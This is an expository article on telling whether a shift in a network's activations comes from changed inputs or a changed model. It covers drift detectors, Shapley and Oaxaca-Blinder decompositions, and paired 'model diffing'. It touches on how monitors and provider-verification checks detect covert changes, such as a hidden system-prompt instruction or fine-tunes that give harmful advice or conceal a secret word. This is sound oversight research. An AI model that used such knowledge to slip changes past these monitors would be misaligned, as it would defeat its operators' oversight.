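# Separating input-distribution change from model change when explaining activation shifts

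## Why one shift in activations can have two causes

A neural network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while turning an input into an output. Operators record them to notice when a deployed network has begun to receive unfamiliar data. Safety researchers also record them, often to feed a probe, which is a small classifier that uses the activations to predict some property of the input, such as harmful intent. If this month's activations differ from last month's, the inputs may have changed, the network may have changed, or both. The activations alone are not enough to determine which of these happened.

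### From input to activation

A network consists of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a bias vector, applies a nonlinear function to every entry and passes the result on. Training sets the weights. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then computes a vector for every token at every layer. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position for a given input. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, labels each number in an activation by model, layer, prompt, token and dimension. A monitor usually holds the layer, position and dimensions fixed, while the prompt and the model can vary.

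In symbols,

h = f(x; weights, state)

Here x is the input and h the activation. The state is whatever the network carries over besides its weights and the current input, such as cached context or a vector that an operator adds to the activations to steer behaviour. The function f is the calculation as the serving software really performs it, numerical precision included. Over a day's traffic a monitor collects many values of h, and the share of them that falls in some region A is

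P(h in A) = the sum of p(x) over all inputs x that f sends into A

where p(x), the input distribution, is how often each input arrives. The monitor supplies the left-hand side. The right-hand side has two ingredients, p and f, and either can move the total.

An input change alters p but not f, and such changes are common. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measured them in WildChat, a collection of a million queries that the public sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. It compared pairs of prompt collections using MAUVE, a score that falls towards 0 as two bodies of text diverge. The average score was 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.05 between prompts from different places.

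A model change alters f and leaves p alone. The purest example is "feature drift" in *Cross-Batch Memory for Embedding Learning* (2019), which is how far the vector for one fixed input moves as training updates the weights. *DiFR* (2025) is a method for checking what a provider actually runs, including whether it uses 4-bit quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) or compresses the cached context. Either can alter the activations without any training.

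A change of internal state does not alter the weights or the current input. Conversation history is the most common example and needs separate treatment.

A probe can begin to fail because its inputs have changed or because the model has changed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on the activations of Google's models perform worse when the inputs shift to long documents or many-turn conversations. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) keeps the inputs fixed and alters their vectors, adding random noise to imitate quantization, shifting them in one direction to imitate fine-tuning, and rotating them to imitate a new architecture. Safety classifiers built on the original vectors then fail badly.

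### Where the input ends and the model begins

The definitions above don't specify the boundary between x and f. A new system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before every user's message) changes f if x means only the user's message, but it changes x if x means the complete token sequence that enters the network. The same question arises for the chat template (the layout and markers that the software wraps around each message) and for a document that a search tool pastes into the context. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a monitor for language models that choose among listed options, sets the boundary in an unusual place. It averages final-layer activations over the text that describes the situation and leaves out the options, so a new list of options does not register as drift.

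There is a mathematical reason why the activations cannot draw the line themselves. *Learning without training* (2025) contains a theorem by which the context in a simple transformer block acts as a small update to the block's weights. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended it to complete modern networks. Let z be the vector that enters a weight matrix W when the prompt is absent, and z_C the vector that enters when the prompt is present. Now add to W the patch

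ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

Multiplying the patched matrix by z gives exactly W z_C, the result the prompt would have produced. A further patch to a scaling vector corrects the part of the signal that bypasses W. Applied layer by layer from the bottom up, the method reproduces every layer's activation without the prompt. In a test on Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, the patched network without the prompt picked the same next token at every step as the original network with the prompt when using 32-bit arithmetic. Agreement fell to 87.5% in less precise 16-bit arithmetic, and a more stable version of the patch restored it to 100%.

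Goldwaser and colleagues showed that an individual activation does not reveal whether a change in the prompt or a change in the weights produced it. Each weight patch works for one token after one particular history, and they recomputed it at every step. They did not show that a single weight edit could replace a new system prompt across a day's traffic, which limits how the theorem applies to monitoring.

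A check on an inference provider can fail because the provider changed the model or because it changed the prompt. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a provider records a compressed trace of the 128 largest values in the final activation, and a verifier reruns the advertised model on the same text and compares the results. Honest runs on different hardware or software disagreed in the exponent (the part of a stored number that gives its order of magnitude) for at most 28 of the 128 values, and the check fails above 38. A different model produced at least 125 mismatches, and a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. The check returns only "false" in both cases, without indicating the cause. The gap between 67 and 125 isn't a reliable clue either, because the models compared were entirely different, and Ong and colleagues concede that slight fine-tuning is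 much harder to detect. A lightly edited network could presumably produce as many mismatches as a prompt edit, or fewer.

Where to draw the line between input and model depends on the question. An analyst should group the system prompt with the model when asking whether the users have changed, since the operator controls both, and with the input when asking what fine-tuning did to the network. Treating the complete token sequence as the input is the safer default because software can log it exactly, but either convention works if the analyst states it.

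### A rise from 0.35 to 0.50

Suppose that one feature of the activations averages 0.2 on chat prompts and 0.8 on code prompts, and that three quarters of the traffic is chat. The monitor's average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. A month later it is 0.50. Two histories fit:

| | Average on chat | Average on code | Share of code | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.80 | 25% | 0.35 |
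| More programmers, same model | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Same users, changed model | 0.35 | 0.95 | 25% | 0.50 |

Combinations of the two causes can also produce the new average. If c is the share of code and d is a rise common to both kinds of prompt, the new average is 0.2 + 0.6c + d, which equals 0.50 whenever 0.6c + d = 0.30. For example, the share of code could be 40% and the rise 0.06. This is one equation with two unknowns, and a larger sample would not resolve it, because it would only make the estimate of 0.50 more precise. The causes can also cancel. If the share of code had gone to 50% while the model's response fell by 0.15 on everything, the average would have stayed at 0.35 and given no reason to investigate.

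Looking at the whole distribution instead of only the average can distinguish the two histories in the table. Suppose every chat prompt gives exactly 0.2 and every code prompt exactly 0.8, so a histogram has two bars. If more programmers arrive and code prompts grow to half the total, the bars stay in place and become equal in height. If the model's response rises by 0.15, the bars keep their heights and move to 0.35 and 0.95.

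It excludes only the model change that somebody thought to write down. A fine-tuned model might instead respond to a third of the chat prompts as if they were code. Half of all traffic would still give 0.2, and the other half (the original 25% plus a converted 25%) would give 0.8, which is the same histogram that the extra programmers would have produced. A change in inputs can also look like a change in the model. An unchanged model would produce bars at 0.35 and 0.95, as a shifted model might, if users had switched to kinds of prompt that give those values.

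Even an unmoved histogram proves little. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, describe a model that adds two numbers, one drawn evenly from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. Swap the two ranges and the inputs have changed completely, while the sums follow the same distribution as before. (The paper gives that distribution as uniform from 0 to 3. It is triangular from 1 to 3, but the argument survives.)

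Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which makes some explanations implausible. For example, a change in what users send is unlikely to rotate every activation vector rigidly at once. *Zero-Direction Probing* (2025), a purely theoretical work, goes further and looks for directions in which the base model's activations do not vary, arguing that any activity there is "unambiguous evidence of change". Such activity does show that something changed, but it may be the inputs. The recorded inputs may simply never have produced variation in that direction, and a new kind of prompt could do so with the same weights. Attributing the activity to the model would require knowing that no possible input could produce it in the base model, which a finite sample of activations cannot establish. Without that knowledge, the full distribution of activations narrows the set of plausible explanations,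 and the analyst has to choose among the rest using assumptions about how users and models tend to change.

### Detectors that assume a fixed network

Much of the work on drift detection avoids the ambiguity by assuming that the model has not changed. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) starts from a trained image classifier. For each connection in a chosen layer, it multiplies the weight by the activation that travels along it, and these products form the image's activation graph. It averages the graphs of training images within each class, measures how far each new image's graph lies from each average, and tests whether those distances are distributed as they are in a clean reference set. On handwritten digits, with noise of the fourth of six strengths in half of the images, the test detected the shift in 93.3% of trials with 100 images each, against 17.6% for a test on the classifier's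 outputs. The method treats every detection as proof that the images come from a new distribution, which was correct in these experiments because no trial altered the network.

An engineer might fine-tune that classifier while the same sort of images keeps arriving. If the averages and reference distances were computed with the old weights, the new graphs will lie at different distances from those averages. Every entry in a graph is multiplied by a weight, so the graph can change even where the incoming activations do not. If the update is large enough, the test will falsely detect a shift in the images. If the engineer recomputes both the averages and the reference distances with the new weights, old and new images pass through the same network again. The test then correctly detects no shift in the images, but it doesn't reveal that the model changed.

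*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) likewise takes a pretrained model f as given and tests whether the latest window of inputs comes from a distribution Q that differs from the original P. The detector sets several confidence thresholds on a sample from P and computes a bound on the share of inputs that should clear each one. It raises an alarm when a window systematically violates these bounds. Because the bounds depend on f's confidence when they were computed, a quantized f that is slightly less confident on the same images can violate them. Under the paper's problem definition, the alarm would still mean that P and Q differ.

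More recent systems keep the assumption. SHIFT-JEV calls the distance between an activation and its nearest neighbours in a reference pool "input drift", a name that already attributes the shift to the inputs. The controller in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer the cause by assigning probabilities to four possibilities, none of which is a changed model: no drift, changed inputs, a changed relation between inputs and correct answers, and drift confined to a subgroup. As defined in the paper, the controller also runs both reference and recent inputs through the current parameters, so comparing their activations tends not to reveal a weight update. An update can still affect the calibration signal, whose reference value dates from normal conditions, but the controller would then have to attribute the change to one of the four possibilities.

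A team that has frozen its weights and serves them on its own machines can read a shift in activations as a shift in inputs. Operators of language-model services often can't, because the network may have changed too. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), which treats monitoring as detecting when a data stream changes, points out that the drift may be in the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools or the refusal policy. Detecting the change shows when it happened, but not which of these caused it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) groups silent provider updates and input drift into one class of failure, "model drift", because the operator experiences both as a model that has changed. That grouping may be adequate for sorting incident reports, but the two problems need different fixes.

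### Information that breaks the tie

The missing information has to come from outside the activations, and the most basic source is a log of the inputs. Seegmiller and Preum could measure how prompts shifted in WildChat, whose queries went to several different models, because they had the text and did not need to infer it from any model's response. But prompts can differ in many ways that a given network ignores, so a log can show that the input distribution p changed without showing that this change caused the activation shift.

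An engineer who has kept last month's model can run this month's logged inputs through it to see what the activations would have been without the update. These activations are used in the four-cell calculation that divides a shift between its causes. The engineer also has to keep the precision settings and serving code, since these are part of f. Comparing the two sets of weights directly takes less compute and needs no prompts. *Watch the Weights* (2025) recommends this on the ground that activation-based methods are limited by the data that researchers choose to run. But a difference in weights shows only that the model changed, and how much of the observed shift that change caused depends on the inputs.

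Where privacy rules or storage costs prevent keeping prompts, a label for each one may be enough. In the example above, each prompt could be tagged "chat" or "code". If the averages within each type are still 0.2 and 0.8, the mix has changed, and if they are 0.35 and 0.95, the model's response to each type has changed. The tag must not come from the monitored network. If software sorted prompts by their activations, the fine-tuned model that treats a third of chat as code would cause those prompts to be tagged as code, and the model change would look like an increase in code prompts. *LargeMonitor* (2026), a system for image classifiers that keep learning after deployment, uses an independent labeller. When its detector finds a shift, a separate multimodal model such as GPT-4o inspects some of the raw images and classifies the cause as new classes, a new domain, corrupted data or a false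 alarm. An outside labeller leaves a smaller version of the original problem, because its provider may update it. Labels also miss changes within a type. If programmers move from Python to database queries, every tag still reads "code", but the average within that type can move with no change to the model.

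## Dividing a shift between inputs, model and their interaction

Two models and two periods of inputs make four combinations, but a monitor that compares the periods records only the old model on the old inputs and the new model on the new inputs. An engineer can fill in the other two, called the hybrid cells, by running logged inputs through the other model or, where that is impossible, by reweighting logged examples to match the other period's mix. With all four cells, the engineer can calculate how much the inputs, the model and their interaction each contributed to the shift.

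Take the earlier example, in which code prompts grow from 25% to 50% of traffic. Suppose that an update arrives in the same month. It leaves the feature's average on chat at 0.2 but raises its average on code from 0.8 to 1.2. The four overall averages are:

| | Old inputs (25% code) | New inputs (50% code) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| New model | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The monitor shows a rise of 0.35, from 0.35 to 0.70. Changing only the inputs adds 0.15, and changing only the model adds 0.10. These sum to 0.25, and the remaining 0.10 is the interaction term.

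### Where the interaction comes from

Write m(model, inputs) for the average in a cell. Then

input effect = m(old, new) − m(old, old)

model effect = m(new, old) − m(old, old)

interaction = m(new, new) − m(old, new) − m(new, old) + m(old, old)

The three lines add up to m(new, new) − m(old, old), whatever the four numbers are. *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* (Biewen, 2012) gives this split for any outcome with two causes and points out that the interaction, in the last line, is the model effect measured on new inputs minus the model effect measured on old inputs, here 0.20 − 0.10. It also equals the input effect under the new model minus the input effect under the old one, or 0.25 − 0.15.

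Writing the average as a sum over kinds of prompt shows what produces the interaction. Let p_k be the old share of kind k, let a_k be the old model's average activation on it, and let Δp_k and Δa_k be the changes in each. The new average is the sum of (p_k + Δp_k)(a_k + Δa_k). Multiplying out and subtracting the old average gives

shift = Σ Δp_k a_k + Σ p_k Δa_k + Σ Δp_k Δa_k

The three sums are the input effect, the model effect and the interaction. In the example, chat contributes nothing to the interaction because the model's response to chat did not change. Code contributes 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 because its share of the traffic rose by 0.25 and the model's response to it rose by 0.4. The formula assumes that the prompts within each kind stay the same on average. If they don't, k can run over individual prompts instead. The same arithmetic applies separately to each dimension of an activation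 vector.

If an update raises the response to every kind of prompt equally, the interaction is zero, because the changes in the shares sum to zero. This is why two terms were enough in the earlier example, where the response to every kind of prompt rose by d. Fine-tuning on one kind of task could easily affect some prompts more than others, and if the mix of those prompts also changes, the interaction will usually matter.

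The interaction can also be negative. Biewen examined the rise in German income inequality between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006. On their own, changes in what the labour market paid for given household characteristics accounted for about 35% of the rise, and tax changes for about 25%. Together they accounted for only 48%. The labour-market changes had moved people to the bottom of the income distribution, where households usually pay no income tax, so the tax changes affected fewer people.

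### Changing the inputs first or the model first

Many analysts want two parts rather than three, and they usually get them by changing one cause at a time. Changing the inputs first moves the average from 0.35 to 0.50, and then changing the model moves it to 0.70, so the inputs get 0.15 and the model 0.20. Changing the model first moves the average from 0.35 to 0.45, and then changing the inputs moves it to 0.70, so the model gets 0.10 and the inputs 0.25. The model's share of the shift is 57% in the first order and 29% in the second, so the order determines which cause appears larger.

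When a step-by-step split changes the inputs and the model one at a time, whichever changes second receives the whole interaction. Biewen proves that such splits agree across all orders only if every interaction is zero. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares the problem to making instant coffee, where credit for the drink goes to the water or the powder, whichever was added last.

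The dates of the changes sometimes suggest an order. If the update shipped on the 1st and the programmers arrived on the 15th, the monitor would have recorded the hybrid average of 0.45 in between, so counting the model change first would match events. The interaction still wouldn't be an effect of the inputs alone, because without the update the programmers would have raised the average by only 0.15.

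Other analysts choose an order by convention. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, ask why a predictive model does worse on one group of patients than on another. They first replace the distribution of baseline variables such as demographics, then that of the remaining inputs, and finally the relation between inputs and outcomes. Each later step starts from distributions already changed, so it includes the interactions with earlier steps. A fixed order keeps figures consistent across comparisons, provided that readers know the order.

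### Averaging over the orders

In *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022) average over both orders instead of choosing one. They do this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each player receives the amount it adds on joining the group, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the inputs and the function that processes them.

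Their method starts from a single case, such as a person whose credit score changed after both the person's finances and the scoring model had changed. With f1 and f2 for the old and new functions and x1 and x2 for the old and new inputs, the formulas are

model's part = ½[f2(x1) − f1(x1)] + ½[f2(x2) − f1(x2)]

inputs' part = ½[f1(x2) − f1(x1)] + ½[f2(x2) − f2(x1)]

Although last month's prompts have no natural pairing with this month's, any equal-sized pairing works here, because averaging the formulas over it leaves only the four cell averages. The model's part is ½(0.10) + ½(0.20) = 0.15, and the inputs' part is ½(0.15) + ½(0.25) = 0.20.

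Budhathoki and colleagues show that the method satisfies two sensible axioms. The dummy axiom requires that a cause that did not change receives zero, and completeness requires that the parts add up to the total change. These axioms don't select the average, because either fixed order satisfies them too. The Shapley value also obeys a symmetry rule, under which two players who add the same amount to every possible group must receive the same share. With two causes, each therefore receives its separate effect plus half of the interaction. Equal halves may be a fair way to divide money between partners, but nothing in a network's behaviour justifies assigning half of an interaction to the model.

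The averaged figures do not predict what would happen if the engineer undid one of the changes. Restoring the old model on today's traffic would lower the average by 0.20, from 0.70 to 0.50, although the model's Shapley part is 0.15. If the old mix of prompts returned and the new model stayed, the average would fall by 0.25, although the inputs' part is 0.20. The Shapley figures would be the same if the inputs added 0.20, the model added 0.15 and there were no interaction. In that case, restoring the old model would lower the average by 0.15.

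Budhathoki and colleagues give a more extreme example. The old function returns its input unchanged, the new function reverses its sign, and the input goes from +1 to −1. The output is 1 both times, so the input and the model each receive a Shapley part of zero even though both changed. They call such cases contrived, and an exact cancellation is unlikely, but a partial one would also mislead. The three-part split reveals the changes by giving −2 for the inputs, −2 for the model and +4 for the interaction.

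They also prove that Shapley parts for successive periods need not add up to the parts for the whole span. Suppose the programmers arrive in February and the update ships in March. The monthly reports will attribute 0.15 to the inputs and then 0.20 to the model, but a quarterly report comparing January with March will attribute 0.20 to the inputs and 0.15 to the model.

Biewen recommends reporting the interaction separately, which suits monitoring well. The Shapley formulas require all four cells, so the engineer already has the interaction. A reader can calculate either fixed-order split or the Shapley parts from the three-part split, but can't recover the three-part split from the Shapley parts alone.

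### Death rates and wage gaps

Demographers faced this problem when comparing death rates. A town with many elderly residents can have a higher death rate than a younger town even if people of the same age are equally likely to die in both. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two such rates into a part due to the populations' composition and a part due to the rates within each age group.

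*Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) sets out Kitagawa's formula, which multiplies each difference in share by the average of the two rates, and each difference in rate by the average of the two shares. In the chat and code example, the average response to code is 1.0 and to chat 0.2, so the change in composition contributes 0.25 × 1.0 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.20. The response to code rises by 0.4 and code's average share is 0.375, so the change in response contributes 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15. With two causes, as here, Kitagawa's formula gives the Shapley values. Kitagawa also provided a three-part version with a separate interaction term.

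In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version based on linear regression, which they used to study wage gaps. An analyst fits one regression to men's wages and another to women's. The coefficients β give the return to each characteristic, such as a year of education, and x stands for a group's average characteristics. The gap in average wages is

x_M β_M − x_F β_F = (x_M − x_F)β_F + x_F(β_M − β_F) + (x_M − x_F)(β_M − β_F)

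The characteristics correspond to a network's inputs and the coefficients to the network. The two standard versions of the decomposition merge the interaction term into one of the other two terms. Because Oaxaca and Blinder attributed the difference in coefficients to discrimination, the choice of version affected how much discrimination a study reported. In 2012, Biewen could find few uses of the three-part form in economics. A regression textbook, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), presents the three-part form as the Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports a separate interaction when it divides a change in jobs' exposure to AI.

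Oaxaca and Sierminska object to treating Kitagawa's method and the Oaxaca-Blinder method as one. They show that Kitagawa's is a special case, equivalent to a regression with a yes-or-no outcome and only categorical explanatory variables. Since an activation can take any value, the chat and code example is by that classification an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition with two categories.

Economists have to estimate their hybrid cells because no survey contains workers with men's characteristics and women's returns. They use a regression to predict what such workers would earn. The Shapley method of Budhathoki and colleagues needs the same step when the function is unknown. They applied it to 595 American heads of household surveyed in 1976 and 1982, whose average logged earnings had risen by about 9%, and attributed 76% of the rise to changed coefficients and 24% to changed characteristics. They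 support the 76% figure by noting that the coefficient for white-collar work fell from 0.43 to 0.26. But under their own formula, a fall in that coefficient reduces the part of the rise attributed to coefficients, so the 76% must come from changes in other coefficients. An engineer who has kept both networks can avoid this uncertainty.

### More than two causes

An operator might change the search tool, the system prompt and the weights in the same week. Three causes give eight cells and six orders, and n causes give 2ⁿ cells and n! orders. Biewen's split extends to this case with an interaction for every pair of causes, every group of three, and so on. The Shapley value still gives one number per cause, which makes it more attractive as the number of causes grows.

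*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) organises the causes with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes. The method replaces old mechanisms with new ones in every possible order and averages each replacement's contribution to the change in a chosen quantity.

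Budhathoki and colleagues tested their method on 30,718 records from a 1994 American census dataset, asking why more men than women earned over $50,000. In their graph, education affects occupation and income, and occupation affects income. Almost the whole gap came from differences in occupation between men and women with the same education. The contributions from differences in education, and from differences in income among people with the same education and occupation, were close to zero. This result depends on the graph, which they built partly from statistical tests and partly from their own knowledge, and which includes no other influence on income. They acknowledge that if the data cannot identify the graph, the data cannot identify the Shapley values either.

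In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) use the same approach to explain why a fixed model performs worse in a new setting. They estimate the missing cells by weighting the original data. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at hospitals in the American Midwest and tested it in the South. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew that the age distribution differed. The model's Brier score, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0366 higher in the South, and they attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. After they added older patients to the training data and retrained, the gap shrank by 36.6%. The experiment confirms that the method can find a shift the researchers had created. It is weaker evidence for the 29.5% figure, because nobody knew the correct share in advance and retraining changes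 the model as well as the age mix.

To explain an activation shift this way, an analyst would replace the prediction error with the activation and add the network's version to the list of causes. Feng and colleagues criticise the method for requiring a complete causal graph, which practitioners seldom have. This criticism is weaker for dividing a shift between inputs and model, because an activation is by definition the result of applying the network to an input. It applies fully to dividing the input change further, for example between a change in the users and a change in the documents that a search tool retrieves for them.

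### Averages and distances

The subtraction used so far to divide the change in an average also works for any other summary of a single distribution, such as its median or variance, because the steps from one cell to the next always add up to the total change. Many drift monitors instead report a distance between the old and new distributions, and distances don't add up in this way.

The simplest example is the distance between two average activation vectors. Suppose the new inputs alone move the average 3 units in one direction, and the new model alone moves it 4 units at a right angle. With no interaction, the combined move is 5 units long, by Pythagoras, although the separate distances add up to 7. If the two moves were instead equal in length and opposite in direction, the total distance would be zero.

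One distance does come with an exact division. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how poorly an old distribution P predicts data from a new distribution Q. It is the sum of Q log(Q/P) over all outcomes. For inputs x and activations h recorded together, it divides as

D(new ‖ old) = D(new x ‖ old x) + the average over new x of D(new h given x ‖ old h given x)

Budhathoki and colleagues chose this divergence for that property. There is no interaction term because the second part uses only the new inputs, just as the model's part does when the inputs change first. But the formula is of little use for a deterministic network, because each input gives exactly one activation. If an update moves that activation even slightly, the old model assigns the new value a probability of zero and the divergence becomes infinite. Most monitors also measure the distribution of h by itself, and the exact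 division no longer holds after summing over the inputs.

Applying Shapley values to the distance makes the parts add up again. Here v(S) is the distance from the old distribution to the one that results from changing only the causes in S. Since v is zero when no causes change and equals the full distance when all of them do, the increases in v add up to the full distance in any order, and so do their averages over all orders. In the example with a right angle, the inputs add 3 if they change first and 5 − 4 = 1 if they change second, an average of 2. The model adds 4 if it changes first and 5 − 3 = 2 if it changes second, an average of 3, so the parts total 5. Budhathoki and colleagues point out that a part can be negative when changing a cause brings the distribution back towards the old one.

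These parts depend on the choice of distance as well as on the activations. The inputs receive 2/5, or 40%, of the distance above. With squared distance, the same moves measure 9, 16 and 25, and the inputs receive 36%. The calculation can also hide a cancellation. When the two causes cancelled in the earlier case, the total distance between the averages was zero, so each cause receives ½(0.15) + ½(0 − 0.15) = 0. Dividing the signed change in the average instead gives +0.15 for the inputs and −0.15 for the model. An analyst who needs to report a distance should therefore also report the distance from the old distribution to each hybrid cell, which is 0.15 for both cells here.

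## Running the same prompts through both models

An engineer with both sets of weights can compute the hybrid cells directly by running the same prompts through the old and new models and comparing the activations for each prompt. Since the inputs are the same, any difference must come from the model or from the software and hardware that run it. Researchers who study how training changes a network call this procedure "model diffing".

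### From a list of prompts to an interval

The engineer chooses a fixed list of n prompts before looking at any activations. The result describes these prompts and may not hold for others.

Both models must receive the same tokens, but giving them the same text doesn't guarantee this. The software around each model may use a different chat template, insert a default system prompt, add a start token, or cut long inputs at a different length. Comparing the two lists of token IDs entry by entry catches all of these differences. If the models split text into tokens differently, the lists won't match, and the same position may hold different text in each model.

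If one of the models is a base model, which has had no training in conversation, the engineer also has to choose a prompt format. The engineer can give both models the chat template, which the base model has rarely seen, or plain text, which suits the base model better than the chat model. Both comparisons are fair, but they measure different things.

The next choice is which layers and positions to record. In most language models, the activation at a token depends on that token and the ones before it, so later positions reflect more of the prompt. If the software puts the same marker at the start of every prompt, the activation there is always the same, so 10,000 prompts provide only one distinct observation at that position.

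The position where activations are recorded can change the conclusion. *Represented but misread* (2026) transferred probes for a text's authorship between base models and their post-trained versions. At positions within the text, the probes lost at most 0.15 d′ on average at any depth, where d′ is the gap between two classes in standard deviations. At the position where the model forms its answer, they transferred only partially. Recording only the text positions would have missed most of what post-training did.

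Both models then process the prompts with the same precision and serving code, unless those are part of the update under study. Neither should generate text, because their responses would soon differ and so would their inputs. For each prompt x_i the engineer subtracts

d_i = h_new(x_i) − h_old(x_i)

and averages the n differences to get d̄, a vector with one entry per dimension. For a single dimension, or for the projection onto a direction chosen in advance, an approximate 95% interval is

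d̄ ± 1.96 s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the n differences.

Here n is the number of prompts, not tokens. A prompt of 500 tokens gives 500 differences that tend to be similar, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. The engineer can average within each prompt first, or use a bootstrap, which draws whole prompts at random with replacement, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times to see how much the average varies. Prompts built from a common template should stay together in these draws.

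If an update raises a feature's activation on half of the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the average difference d̄ is zero even though the model has changed. The engineer should therefore also report the typical size of the individual differences and compare it with the noise floor.

### What pairing removes

Activations often vary more across prompts than they change in an update. In the chat and code example, the old model's feature is 0.2 on every chat prompt and 0.8 on every code prompt, and a quarter of the prompts are code. If an update adds 0.15 to the feature on every prompt, and an engineer runs 400 prompts through the old model and a different 400 through the new one, each average depends on how many code prompts are in its sample. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0.11 to 0.19. With the same 400 prompts in both models, the difference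 is exactly 0.15 on every prompt, so the interval has zero width.

In general, the variance of the paired average is

(σ_old² + σ_new² − 2ρ σ_old σ_new) / n

where σ_old and σ_new are the standard deviations of the activation across prompts under each model, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' activations on the same prompt. Two separate samples of n prompts would lack the term with ρ. An update that leaves most prompts in roughly their old order gives a ρ near 1, so most of the variance cancels.

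Pairing does not remove variation in an update's effect across prompts. The update that left chat alone and raised the response to code from 0.8 to 1.2 gives paired differences of 0 on chat and 0.4 on code. With 400 prompts, a quarter of them code, the average difference is 0.10 ± 0.017, compared with ± 0.049 for separate samples. The remaining uncertainty comes from the update affecting some prompts more than others, which the engineer would want to know.

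Pairing also keeps any change in traffic out of the comparison, which a larger sample could not do.

### Why the models need common coordinates

Subtracting one activation from another assumes that each dimension plays the same role in both models. Nothing in training from scratch ensures this. Suppose that one layer produces a vector h and the next multiplies it by a matrix W. Choose any rotation Q, and build a second network that produces Qh and multiplies it by WQᵀ. Its result is

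WQᵀQh = Wh

so the two networks behave identically. Their activations nevertheless differ by (Q − I)h, where I is the identity matrix, and this can be larger than h itself. The difference reflects only an arbitrary choice of axes.

Equal width does not make two models' activations comparable. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which were trained independently but both have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. Software would subtract one model's activations from the other's without raising an error, yet probes trained on one model's activations performed at chance on the other's in a trivia test.

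A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them, so it largely keeps the parent's activation coordinates, but this isn't guaranteed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) concerns distilled models whose activations had rotated relative to the base model's, although the base model's probes still worked on them. The longer the training that separates two models, the less an engineer should infer from the direction of a difference between their activations.

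If an operator replaces one model with an unrelated one of the same width, the effects computed from the four cells will still add up to the total shift. The monitor reads raw coordinates, so the replacement does change its readings. But the size of the model effect would be weak evidence of whether the two models process prompts differently.

### Replaying logged traffic

Replay means rerunning logged traffic through a retained copy of the old model. This fills the cell for the old model on the new inputs. In the worked example, where the monitor rose from 0.35 to 0.70, that cell was 0.50. This value is enough to divide the rise between the input change and the model change, if the inputs are changed first. To separate the interaction, the engineer also runs last month's prompts through the new model, which fills the remaining cell.

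The log should hold token sequences instead of raw text, along with the system prompt and any documents that a search tool supplied. Otherwise a template change between the two months will alter the replayed inputs. Conversations are harder to replay because earlier replies in the log came from whichever model was serving at the time. Replaying takes a modest amount of compute, since the old model only has to process each prompt and a random sample of the traffic is usually enough.

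The retained copy also needs to be checked. Running last month's prompts through it should reproduce the 0.35 that the monitor recorded. If the result is 0.38, something besides the weights has changed, perhaps the precision or the serving code, and without this check the engineer would have attributed the extra 0.03 to the inputs.

A comparison on test prompts, by contrast, fills none of the four cells. For the update that affects only code, the model effect would be 0.40 on a test set of programming questions and zero on a test set of casual chat. Both results are correct for their prompts, but the operator can't use either one alone to work out how much of the live rise of 0.35 came from the update, because that depends on how often each kind of prompt arrives. Most published matched-prompt studies use prompts that the researchers chose, so they show that an update changed the activations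 on those prompts, but not how much of any live shift it caused.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) applied the procedure to 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance about baking cakes. Six had learned to give harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. One had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The parent models were seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

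Minder and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of ordinary web text to each fine-tuned model and its parent. They took the paired differences in middle-layer activations for the first five tokens, then averaged them over the texts at each position. To read each averaged vector, they inserted it into a prompt whose pattern leads the model to repeat a word, and recorded which words the model predicted. For the model fine-tuned to favor cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web text was unrelated to cats. Between 20% and 80% of the top twenty words related to the training, depending on the type of fine-tuning and the parent model.

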